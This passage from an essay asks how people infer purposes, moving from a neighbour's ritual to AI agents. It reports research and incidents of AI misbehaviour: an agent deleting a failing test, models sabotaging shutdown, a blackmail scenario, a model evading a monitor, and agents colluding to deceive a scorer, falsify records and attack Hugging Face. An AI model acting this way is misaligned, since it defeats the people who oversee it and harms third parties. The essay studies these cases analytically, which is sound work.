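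He has more trouble working out what her faith is in. Buchak gives the example of someone who donates all her money to the charity Oxfam. The donation may show faith that God exists, but only if she also assumes that God commands extreme generosity and that Oxfam uses money well, and she is taking a risk on those claims too. Similarly, the woman at the gate could have faith in the water, in her grandmother or in the good sense of her whole village. If her grandmother admitted to having made up the custom, he would learn something about which it was from how the woman responded.

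Faith also comes in degrees, and an act that risks little shows only a little faith. Someone may have enough faith in God to attend a service but not enough to give away everything she owns. The woman risks almost nothing by pouring a jug of water, so even a year of it wouldn't show much faith. If she refused to vaccinate her children because she believed the water already protected them, he would have far better evidence.

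### When "faith" is an explanation

"She acts on faith" therefore explains the pouring if the speaker can say which claim she is relying on, what she could lose, and what she would do if the evidence went against that claim. Others could then find out if he was wrong.

If he can say none of this, he has only noticed that her behaviour has no purpose he recognises and that she seems otherwise respectable. The words would fit equally well if she poured milk, or poured at midnight. He may also be using them because she wears a headscarf or lights candles, and would have called a local man with the same jug "crazy". In that case the difference between the two labels comes from his stereotypes. It may also be unfair to the man, whose grandmother could have brought the custom from abroad without explaining it to her family.

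The kinder label can also do harm, because people who respect a religion may be reluctant to ask questions about it. Suppose the woman begins to pour forty jugs each morning, and starts again from the first if she spills a drop. The neighbour, who has decided she is devout, sees only more devotion. Catholic priests have long known of believers who repeatedly confess the same trivial sin and can't feel forgiven, a condition they call scrupulosity. They can recognise it because they know how much confession the Church asks for. Likewise, the woman's cousin could tell the neighbour that everyone at home pours one jug, and that nobody minds if some spills.

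## Whether these methods work on AI agents

The neighbour knows a lot about the woman at the gate, even if he finds her strange. She feels cold and hunger, she probably worries about her children, and she has a cousin who can explain the custom. Someone who can't make sense of an AI agent has much less information to work with. An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Most agents rely on a language model, a large neural network that developers train to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and then to act as a helpful assistant.

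Suppose a programmer asks an agent to get her program to pass all its tests. The agent deletes the one test the program keeps failing, and the remaining tests all pass. She wants to know what the agent was trying to do.

### Currie's case against empathy

To simulate the agent, the programmer would have to start from beliefs and desires like the agent's. Currie (2026) argues in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* that a chatbot has no beliefs or desires.

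Currie considers three accounts of empathy. On the first, empathising means feeling something like what the other feels, and ChatGPT feels nothing. The second, from the philosopher L. A. Paul, requires us to understand what someone values in the way she values it. Currie's example is Sarah, a Californian activist deciding whether to leave home to study environmental law. To take up her point of view, we must know that she cares about justice and also grasp what her own beach and neighbours mean to her. Currie thinks nothing matters to ChatGPT in this way.

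The third account requires us to share or understand the other's beliefs. Currie denies that ChatGPT has beliefs, even if it always gives the same answer to the same question, because a new belief should also change a believer's other behaviour. For example, someone who believed a report that women on Mars are treated unfairly would treat her own female colleagues there differently.

The first account matters little for inferring a purpose, since a chess player can see what her opponent is aiming at without sharing his nerves. The argument about beliefs matters more but is less convincing. If a programmer tells an agent that a file has moved, the agent will usually look in the new place and update other files that refer to the old one. Currie's claim that ChatGPT learns nothing permanent from a conversation is more convincing, but we can often tell what a man with severe amnesia is trying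 to do from what he has in mind at the moment.

Currie also cites ChatGPT's statement that it has no personal preferences, though she recognises that its developers may have trained it to say so. She accepts that ChatGPT might have values of its own if it could question the world in pursuit of a goal. AI agents search websites and run code to complete tasks, so her conclusion about a chatbot may not apply to them.

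### Empathising with a character

Currie accepts that we can empathise with a character in a novel, because the author tells us enough to imagine what the character wants. This matters if talking to a chatbot is like talking to a character. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues to treat a language model's side of a conversation as role-play. On this view, the model produces what a certain character would say, and we needn't suppose that anyone behind the words feels or means them.

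Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, develop a similar idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think that a language model learns to simulate many characters when developers train it to predict text, and that further training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms. This is compatible with Shanahan's warning against mistaking the performance for a person, because a reader can predict what a jealous husband in a novel will do without thinking that he exists.

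Some of the evidence is anecdotal. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude once promised to bring snacks to the company's staff itself, and said they would know it by its blue blazer and red tie. Someone who thought of Claude as a program without a body would not have expected this, but an office worker might say something like it.

persona-garden-patch's summary of the evidence, *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also produced signs of a desire for world domination and an impulse to sabotage. The proposed explanation is that cheating implies a malicious character, whose other traits then appear too. This accounts for such different kinds of bad behaviour appearing together. But most people who cheat at work don't want to rule the world, so someone who imagined being a cheat would probably have predicted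 only more dishonesty. The result fits a villain in a story better than a real person, which suggests that Hutto's stories may be a better guide to a language model than our own reactions are.

If the persona view is right, simulation should be partly reliable. The programmer could ask what a helpful but hurried assistant would do about a failing test, but she would first have to know which character she was dealing with. Freire and colleagues report the concern that a language model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable one of its own. People can be inconsistent too, but rephrasing a question rarely changes their character.

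### Minds without our kind of empathy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, describes a case in which simulation would fail completely. In *Sympathetic Minds*, on Read the Sequences, he argues that other people's brains are too complex to understand by building a theory from scratch, and that we can predict them only because each of us has a similar brain and can make it behave similarly. An AI wouldn't need to use its own mind this way, because it could model a person separately, perhaps with methods quite different from those it used for its own decisions.

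Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that chooses whatever action leads to the most paperclips. It would treat people as machines with buttons to press, and might display a smile because that would make them more helpful. An observer who asked what would make *him* smile would conclude that the AI was happy or friendly. To understand such systems, Yudkowsky recommends studying natural selection, which does nothing to relieve a dying animal's pain because relief would not help the animal reproduce.

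He wrote this before today's language models existed. They learn from human writing, which is a reason to expect them to resemble people that doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser. His example still shows why a friendly conversation is weak evidence for the persona view, since a very different system that benefited from seeming human would produce one just as a human-like character would.

### When goals and beliefs are both unknown

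The rationality account doesn't require the agent to resemble us, and Dennett applied it to chess computers. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why it is harder to use on language models than on animals.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked how to test a detector for deliberate deception by an AI. The test would need clear examples of deception, and identifying them would require knowing what the AI believed and wanted. If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. With an animal we can usually assume the desire, since most of what animals do serves feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. If a dog leaves the sausages alone until its owner goes out, we assume that it wanted them all along and infer that it expected the owner to stop it.

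We can see what a language model does but may know neither of the other two. Training rewards the model for reducing its errors, but Smith and colleagues compare calling this its goal to saying that every animal's goal is to spread its genes. Spreading genes may explain how an animal came to behave as it does, but it isn't what the animal is thinking about.

The deleted test illustrates the problem.

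| What the agent might be after | What it might believe |
|---|---|
| A program that works | The test itself contains a mistake |
| A report with no failures | Nobody will look at how it got there |
| Whatever the programmer wants | She would like the test removed |
| Nothing beyond the deletion, which is a habit from training | Nothing that matters here |

The programmer could check the second explanation by telling the agent that a colleague will review its changes. If it then leaves the test alone, it may have been relying on nobody looking. But it may also have taken her remark as a hint that she wants the test kept, or as a cue to play a careful employee. Currie thinks that new information changes too little in a language model to count as belief, but Smith and colleagues worry that it changes too much, because a small change to the context can alter what the model seems to believe or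 which role it plays. An experimenter may then not know which of the two she has changed.

The fourth explanation is hard to rule out for another reason. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned to trick its owner into thinking it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, the simpler explanation becomes more likely.

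Smith and colleagues see the same uncertainty in a language model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. This could have been a plan to get past the monitor, but Smith and colleagues guess it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow.

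The argument shows that we lack an assumption about language models that we rely on with animals, but users often have a substitute. Smith and colleagues give the example of a programmer who says that Gemini, Google's model, is confused because it "thinks" she is using one software tool when she is using another. She corrects her instructions and tries again. She can infer what it believes because she assumes it is trying to do the task she gave it, much as we assume the dog is hungry. This works well as long as the assumption is true. But if she suspects that the agent is pursuing something else, she can't use the assumption to find out.

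### Whether we could have a theory of language models

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that nobody could have a usable theory of a large neural network. He imagines a multiplier that looks up every answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it gets 120 multiplications right, we know only that it works for those 120. We trust an ordinary calculator with numbers we have never tried because we understand how it multiplies. A full theory of a neural network would have to list billions of connection strengths, and we could get a prediction from it only by running the network. Worden concludes that we cannot reliably infer from a network passing one test that it will pass the next, even if the two tests look almost the same.

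This reasoning would also imply that we can't predict our friends, since nobody has a list of the connections in their brains. We predict them using rough generalisations about what people want and notice, which often hold in new cases. Worden could reply that an engineer has to rule out rare disasters, whereas a friend can be wrong now and then without much harm. That is a fair reason not to rely on rough generalisations for safety, but they may still be useful for working out what an agent is doing. However, the generalisations we use for people come from long experience of people, so they might mislead us about machines.

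### How well people predict AI systems

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied one such generalisation. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change what people expected of the other. When it did, people seemed to reason much as they would about a person. For example, after seeing a model correctly answer a question about Hume's view of morality, they were more confident that it could tell which of two acts, one of them a stabbing, was clearly wrong. The survey didn't name a particular model. When the researchers put both questions to a version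 of Llama 2, it answered the one about Hume correctly but got the other one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their right and wrong answers matched people's expectations. To do this on a large scale, they used a small language model, trained on the survey, in place of the participants. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best for an imaginary user who would rely on a model if she was at least 50% sure it would answer correctly. For a user who had to be 99% sure, it scored worst, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the best model. The difference is small and all eight models are now old, but the finding illustrates how an impressive answer can make people too confident about the next one. It concerns a model's abilities rather than its goals.

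In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants predicted a chatbot's personality from its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. Their predictions correlated with its behaviour on all fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse. But participants tended to overestimate its desirable traits, and they underestimated how much it would flatter and agree with users. They may have assumed that it would follow the instructions as a conscientious person would, and overlooked tendencies it had learned in training.

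The largest of the recent experiments asked people to work out a rule from behaviour. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts that one of 25 algorithms had ranked. After some practice with feedback, the participants predicted which of two new posts the same algorithm would put higher. The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions:

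1. It uses a concept that people readily think of.
2. That concept forms a single idea.
3. The algorithm applies the concept as people would.

People were right 85% of the time about algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time about the others, when guessing would have given 50%. An algorithm's complexity mattered little. People did well when a large language model had ranked the posts by quality of writing, and poorly when a simple program had counted commas. This is good evidence that people can predict a neural network without a theory of its connections.

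The experiment also shows how hard it is to discover a purpose that people wouldn't have thought of. Only 133 participants described the algorithm's rule completely or almost completely, and 125 of them had an algorithm that met all three conditions. When likes, shares and replies had nothing to do with the ranking, 44% of participants still thought they did. Two participants made almost perfect predictions because they had noticed that posts 15 to 17 days old came lower, but the algorithm was actually ranking posts by how often they used words like "I" and "me". They could predict the ranking without knowing the rule behind it, just as the neighbour can predict tomorrow's pouring without knowing what it is for.

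These results partly support the simulationists. A brain and a neural network work very differently, yet a person can use her own sense of good writing to predict the network's rankings, because the two mostly agree. But she has to know where they agree, and anyone who trusted Llama 2's moral judgement because of its answer about Hume would have got this wrong. An AI agent may also be harder to predict than these algorithms, because it takes many steps and may be balancing several aims, while each algorithm did one thing and never changed.

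Learning how a system works may help. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants learned either how one works or only what it does, then used it to write cover letters. Grammatical errors appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned how it works, and in 22% of those accepted by the others. Theory-theorists would expect better information to help, but the experiment was small and tested how well people caught mistakes, not how well they predicted them. Popowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which revealing how a model worked could make people worse at predicting it, because the explanation was too complicated to use.

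### Asking a model for its reasons

The programmer can ask the agent why it deleted the test. According to McGeer, people's answers to such questions are useful because people then try to live by what they have said. If the agent replies that the test was out of date and promises to check with her next time, it may keep the promise for the rest of the conversation, but the promise will have no effect on the next conversation unless something carries it over.

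Worden adds that conversation depends on common ground, the understanding of the world that two speakers share, and that language models have no stable representation of it. Models often keep good track of what a user has told them, so this claim is too strong if it means that they can't. But Freire and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy can decline over a long conversation, and a user may not notice when the model has lost track of what was said.

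We also have less to check the answers against. We catch people lying when their actions contradict what they say they believe. A chatbot gives us only words, as Smith and colleagues point out, so when it contradicts itself we may not know which statement to believe. With an agent, we can also check its actions. If it says that the test was out of date but leaves ten older tests in place, the programmer has a reason to doubt it.

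Zawidzki's idea of mindshaping applies to language models up to a point. Developers train a model to behave like a helpful assistant, as parents and teachers train children in the ways of their community, and the training makes the model easier to understand. But the same training could teach the model to give the explanations users expect, whether or not they are correct.

### Seeing too much and too little

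People readily see a mind in anything that talks. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, attributed understanding and empathy to it from superficial cues in its replies. One evolutionary explanation is that mistaking a bush for a predator did our ancestors far less harm than mistaking a predator for a bush. The impression may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer. Experience may not weaken it either, since people who use language models more often are more inclined to think them conscious.

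This can lead to bad predictions. Suppose the agent apologises at length for deleting the test. A colleague who apologised like that would probably be ashamed and avoid doing it again. If the programmer assumes the agent is ashamed too, she may stop checking its work.

But it is also a mistake to deny that a system has a goal when assuming one would help to predict what it does. Someone who refuses to think of a chess program as wanting to protect its queen will play worse against it. In Lebrun and colleagues' experiment, some people put robots' offers down to programming or malfunction, which suggests that this mistake may come naturally too. If the programmer puts the deletion down to a glitch, she may just restore the test and lock the file. But if the agent's goal was a report with no failures, it might next change the settings so that the test never runs. She could have predicted this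 by asking what anyone who wanted only a clean report would do.

Freire and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that AI systems really have the intentions people attribute to them. Even if they are right, the programmer can still predict what the agent will do by supposing that its goal is a clean report. Psychologists distinguish attributing agency, such as the ability to plan, from attributing experience, such as the ability to feel pain. She can suppose that the agent has this goal without supposing that failure would disappoint it. If it then leaves the settings alone and repairs the program, she should stop attributing that goal to it.

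## How investigators establish what an AI agent was trying to do

The programmer whose agent deleted a failing test can think of at least four purposes that would explain the deletion. She could look for four kinds of evidence to choose between them.

| Evidence | What she might find | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Its other acts | It also switched off the program's warnings, so it probably wanted a clean report | Whether it thought she wanted one too |
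| The reasoning it wrote as it worked | It wrote that the test was out of date | Whether that was its reason or an excuse |
| Its behaviour when she changes one condition | It leaves the test alone if she says that tests matter more than a clean report | How it would behave in conditions she hasn't tried |
| Measurements of its internal states | A state that usually precedes deletions appeared before it had read the test | Whether that state caused the deletion |

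### Models that resisted shutdown

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) describe experiments by their organisation, Palisade Research, in which AI models had to solve simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that its computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the instructions included the words "allow yourself to be shut down", three models, all from OpenAI, still sometimes resisted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

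Someone who imagines being the model will probably think it resisted shutdown because it wanted to survive, since that is why she would resist. But the experimenters had given the model a task that it couldn't finish once the computer was off, so it may have resisted in order to finish the task. These two purposes lead to different predictions.

| What the model wants | If shutdown comes after the task | If the model will also be wiped and replaced | If the instructions clearly put shutdown first |
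|---|---|---|---|
| To go on existing | It resists | It resists more | It still resists |
| To finish the task, whatever anyone says | It complies | No change | It still resists |
| To follow its instructions, which it thinks put the task first | It complies | No change | It complies |

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a test of these predictions, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The third time the model asked for a problem, it was told that its next request would trigger the shutdown. The researchers counted it as complying only if it made that request at once. It complied in 7% of 1,000 runs of the original version. Not all the other runs were sabotage, because saving its answers first also counted as a failure. When warned that it should allow the shutdown, the model complied 84% of the time.

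The researchers then made it clear that shutdown took priority over everything else and that the model should keep asking for problems. It complied in all 1,000 runs. It also always complied when they added that a newer model would replace it. Under the original instructions, it always complied if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results in 500 runs each.

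These results fit the last row of the table best. They don't prove that the model never resists under clear instructions. If it resisted in 0.3% of runs, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no resistance in a thousand runs. DeepMind's researchers also say that the models may have a mild preference for survival that this experiment is too crude to detect.

Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. Whenever it failed to comply after the warning, it had written that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its work. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. When Schlatter and colleagues asked models to explain their behaviour, many answered that they had needed to complete the task. One claimed to have followed instructions to override the shutdown, although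 it had been given the opposite instructions.

In follow-up experiments, Palisade's researchers also tried clearer instructions, and resistance fell but didn't disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own set-up and found it less effective than theirs. Palisade also found that models resisted substantially more often when told that they would "never run again". This could reflect a weak wish to survive, which clear instructions outweigh. But Schlatter and colleagues think the models probably recognised the situation as fictional, in which case they may have been playing a character who is afraid to die.

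A commenter on Palisade's post suggested another purpose, which was to earn points. Developers train reasoning models on problems that a program marks automatically, and the models may keep acting as if a hidden grader were scoring them. The commenter rewrote the instructions so that a model would earn points for letting the shutdown happen. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini avoided it once. But the new instructions were also clearer than the old ones, so the result doesn't show whether the models were trying to earn points or to do as asked.

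Another dispute concerns what counts as self-preservation. In the comments on DeepMind's post, one critic argued that staying on is useful for almost any task, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers. Clear instructions may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. One of DeepMind's researchers replied that the model had only needed to reason about its current task, and that the experiment was no longer evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. Both treat staying on as a means to finishing the maths, but they disagree about how far the model would extend the same reasoning to other tasks, which this experiment didn't test.

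Palisade later tested thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

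Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the 67%, since the instruction would have been clear to a person. A strong wish to survive doesn't explain it either, because the resistance nearly vanished after one more sentence. Grok 4 may have given the task too much weight. Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one task in which nobody could be harmed, especially when most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

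A working paper quoted in Fortune (2026) says that AI models disabled shutdown "to preserve their peers". To establish that purpose, an experimenter would have to show that the models do less to protect something that isn't a peer, such as an ordinary program their task depends on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

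*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned about the agents' motives in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three researchers had about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and could trace most messages to the agent that wrote them.

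Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task, so they did not need to steal the answers. They held back from submitting it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible and so had no legitimate solution to steal. They thought they needed a way to make cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there that would help them understand the scorer.

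The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the string. An investigator who knew this but forgot that the agents didn't know it would make the same egocentric error as the child who points to Anne's box. She would think the attack was pointless or look for a more sinister purpose.

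The agents' other actions fit this explanation. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of their activity on the message board concerned ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with the test. One agent that had coordinated much of this work supported the attack because it hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

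Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. The agents identified an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. They classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the categories overlap (an attacker might want to see another agent's run to learn about the scorer) and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail. The fact that the attackers already had answers they thought they couldn't use is better evidence of their motives.

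Many agents had a less definite purpose and joined only in the broad hope of finding something useful to share. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which would make no sense if each cared only about its own score. Several of these believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose, and they often mentioned helping their peers in their written reasoning. Their helpfulness may partly have been a habit, since one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

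Written reasoning was especially useful where the acts alone could mislead. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of what they had done, which looks like an attempt to hide from people. But in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. An agent that wanted to deceive people might leave that out of its reasoning. These agents, though, wrote openly about cheating, and many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, so they seem unlikely to have been writing for a human reader.

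The investigation had serious limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues state themselves:

- There was too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and was one of the two models involved in the attack. They can't rule out that it misled them.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases they found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.
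- They looked almost entirely at one week. They didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting. They stand by their conclusions.

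They also had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't change one condition and see what happened, as DeepMind's researchers did. A good test would be to put that model in a sealed copy of the situation and tell some of the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the string. If those agents submitted the string and stopped, while the rest went on investigating the scorer, this would strongly support Wijk and colleagues' conclusion. If the agents who were told this kept investigating, they must have wanted something else as well.

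### The lesson of the ape-language studies

In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They thought both fields had relied too much on anecdotes, been too ready to attribute human traits to their subjects, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. The best-known cautionary case from the ape studies is Nim, a chimpanzee who seemed to make sentences in sign language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed the videotapes, he found that Nim had often been copying signs his teacher had just made.

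A vivid transcript can mislead in the same way. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude then threatened to expose the affair. The transcript doesn't show whether Claude wanted to survive, wanted to carry on with its work, or was continuing a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. To find out, experimenters would have to vary the story, as DeepMind's researchers varied the shutdown instructions.

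An anecdote can still be important, because one case is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. A safety team may reasonably act on it before anyone knows the motive. The comparison with apes also applies less well to the attack on Hugging Face, where the harm was real and the investigators had a large body of evidence. But the comparison is a good reason to be cautious about the motives Sol attributed to other agents, since Sol's errors or sympathies would not be obvious from its summaries.

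### Looking for a goal that the experimenter already knows

In both cases, investigators had to explain something that nobody had asked the model to do. Researchers can also give a model a goal and see whether their methods detect it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a grid to a goal square one step at a time, using a text map that showed every wall. The researchers then compared its steps with the shortest routes.

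The model chose worse steps on larger grids and on grids with more walls. But it did about equally well when a grid was rotated or reflected, or when the start and goal were swapped. This suggests that it was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the map.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, not that it had a second goal of collecting keys, as an observer might conclude. If they are right, this is closer to a habit than to a plan, like the dog that whines at the door because whining has opened it before.

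An agent may also take a wrong step that is sensible given a false belief. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained a small program called a probe to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their real positions, but it was worse at finding walls. When the model took a step that was wrong on the real grid, that step was right on the reconstructed grid 58% of the time on average.

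This kind of evidence would help investigators identify the false beliefs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it is less conclusive than it seems. There are only four possible steps, and often two of them lead towards the goal, so some of these matches must be luck. The model's steps also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, which suggests that the probe recovered a cruder picture of the grid than the one the model was using. Altering the activity in a single layer of the network didn't change the model's choices. Arghal and colleagues had to alter every layer at once to have an effect, so they haven't established that the model uses the picture they found to choose its steps.

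Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) present better evidence of a cause in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a language model programming tasks with two to four parts and looked for internal activity that represented the part it would do next. They found it in 122 of the network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text. Shortly before the model began writing the next part, they could correctly describe it from these heads alone over 90% of the time. When they transferred the activity to a program in a different programming language, the model usually carried out the same operation in that language.

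The model repeatedly reread the task description, compared it with what it had already written, and worked out what remained. It didn't seem to hold this goal in mind as a person might. When the researchers changed what a larger set of these heads could read in the description, the model switched to a different operation about 94% of the time. Some philosophers would deny that a state the model has to keep reconstructing is an intention, but for predicting behaviour, it matters more that the goal depends so heavily on the text. If other models work the same way, it would be less surprising that a few words about priority could end their resistance to shutdown.

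These methods are not yet ready to reveal a hidden purpose. When the model had to infer a rule from examples instead of reading a task, Sen Sharma and colleagues' description was right only 36% of the time on average. In conversation, the descriptions didn't always match what the model went on to say. Models of the size they studied also didn't reliably keep pursuing a goal when something got in the way, and trying a second route after the first one fails is one of the cues even infants use to recognise a purpose. Above all, the researchers in both studies could check their measurements against a goal they already knew, which someone investigating an unexplained act can't do.

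### A consistent wrong goal or a mess

An agent that fails may have the wrong goal, or it may have no stable goal at all. The neighbour had a similar question when he wondered whether the woman at the gate had a purpose or was crazy. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the difference by giving a model the same task many times. They divide its error into bias, which is the same each time, and variance, which changes from run to run. A failure is more "incoherent" when variance makes up a larger share of the error.

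For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and a model answers it four times. If we measure error by its square, the division works like this:

| Answers | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 18, 10, 18 | 16 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became, and that larger models weren't always more coherent. They therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

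This is a useful way to make the question precise, but an agent can make a consistent error without having the wrong goal. The agents attacking Hugging Face shared a false belief about the scorer, and a model that is wrong about a grid's layout may take the same wrong turn every time while trying to reach the right square.

Varied behaviour can also serve a single purpose. In DeepMind's original version of the shutdown experiment, Gemini sometimes tried to submit its answers early, sometimes saved them and sometimes inspected the shutdown program. An investigator who recorded only these actions would find Gemini inconsistent. Its behaviour would seem much more consistent if she asked whether it was trying to avoid losing its work, but she would first have to think of that purpose.
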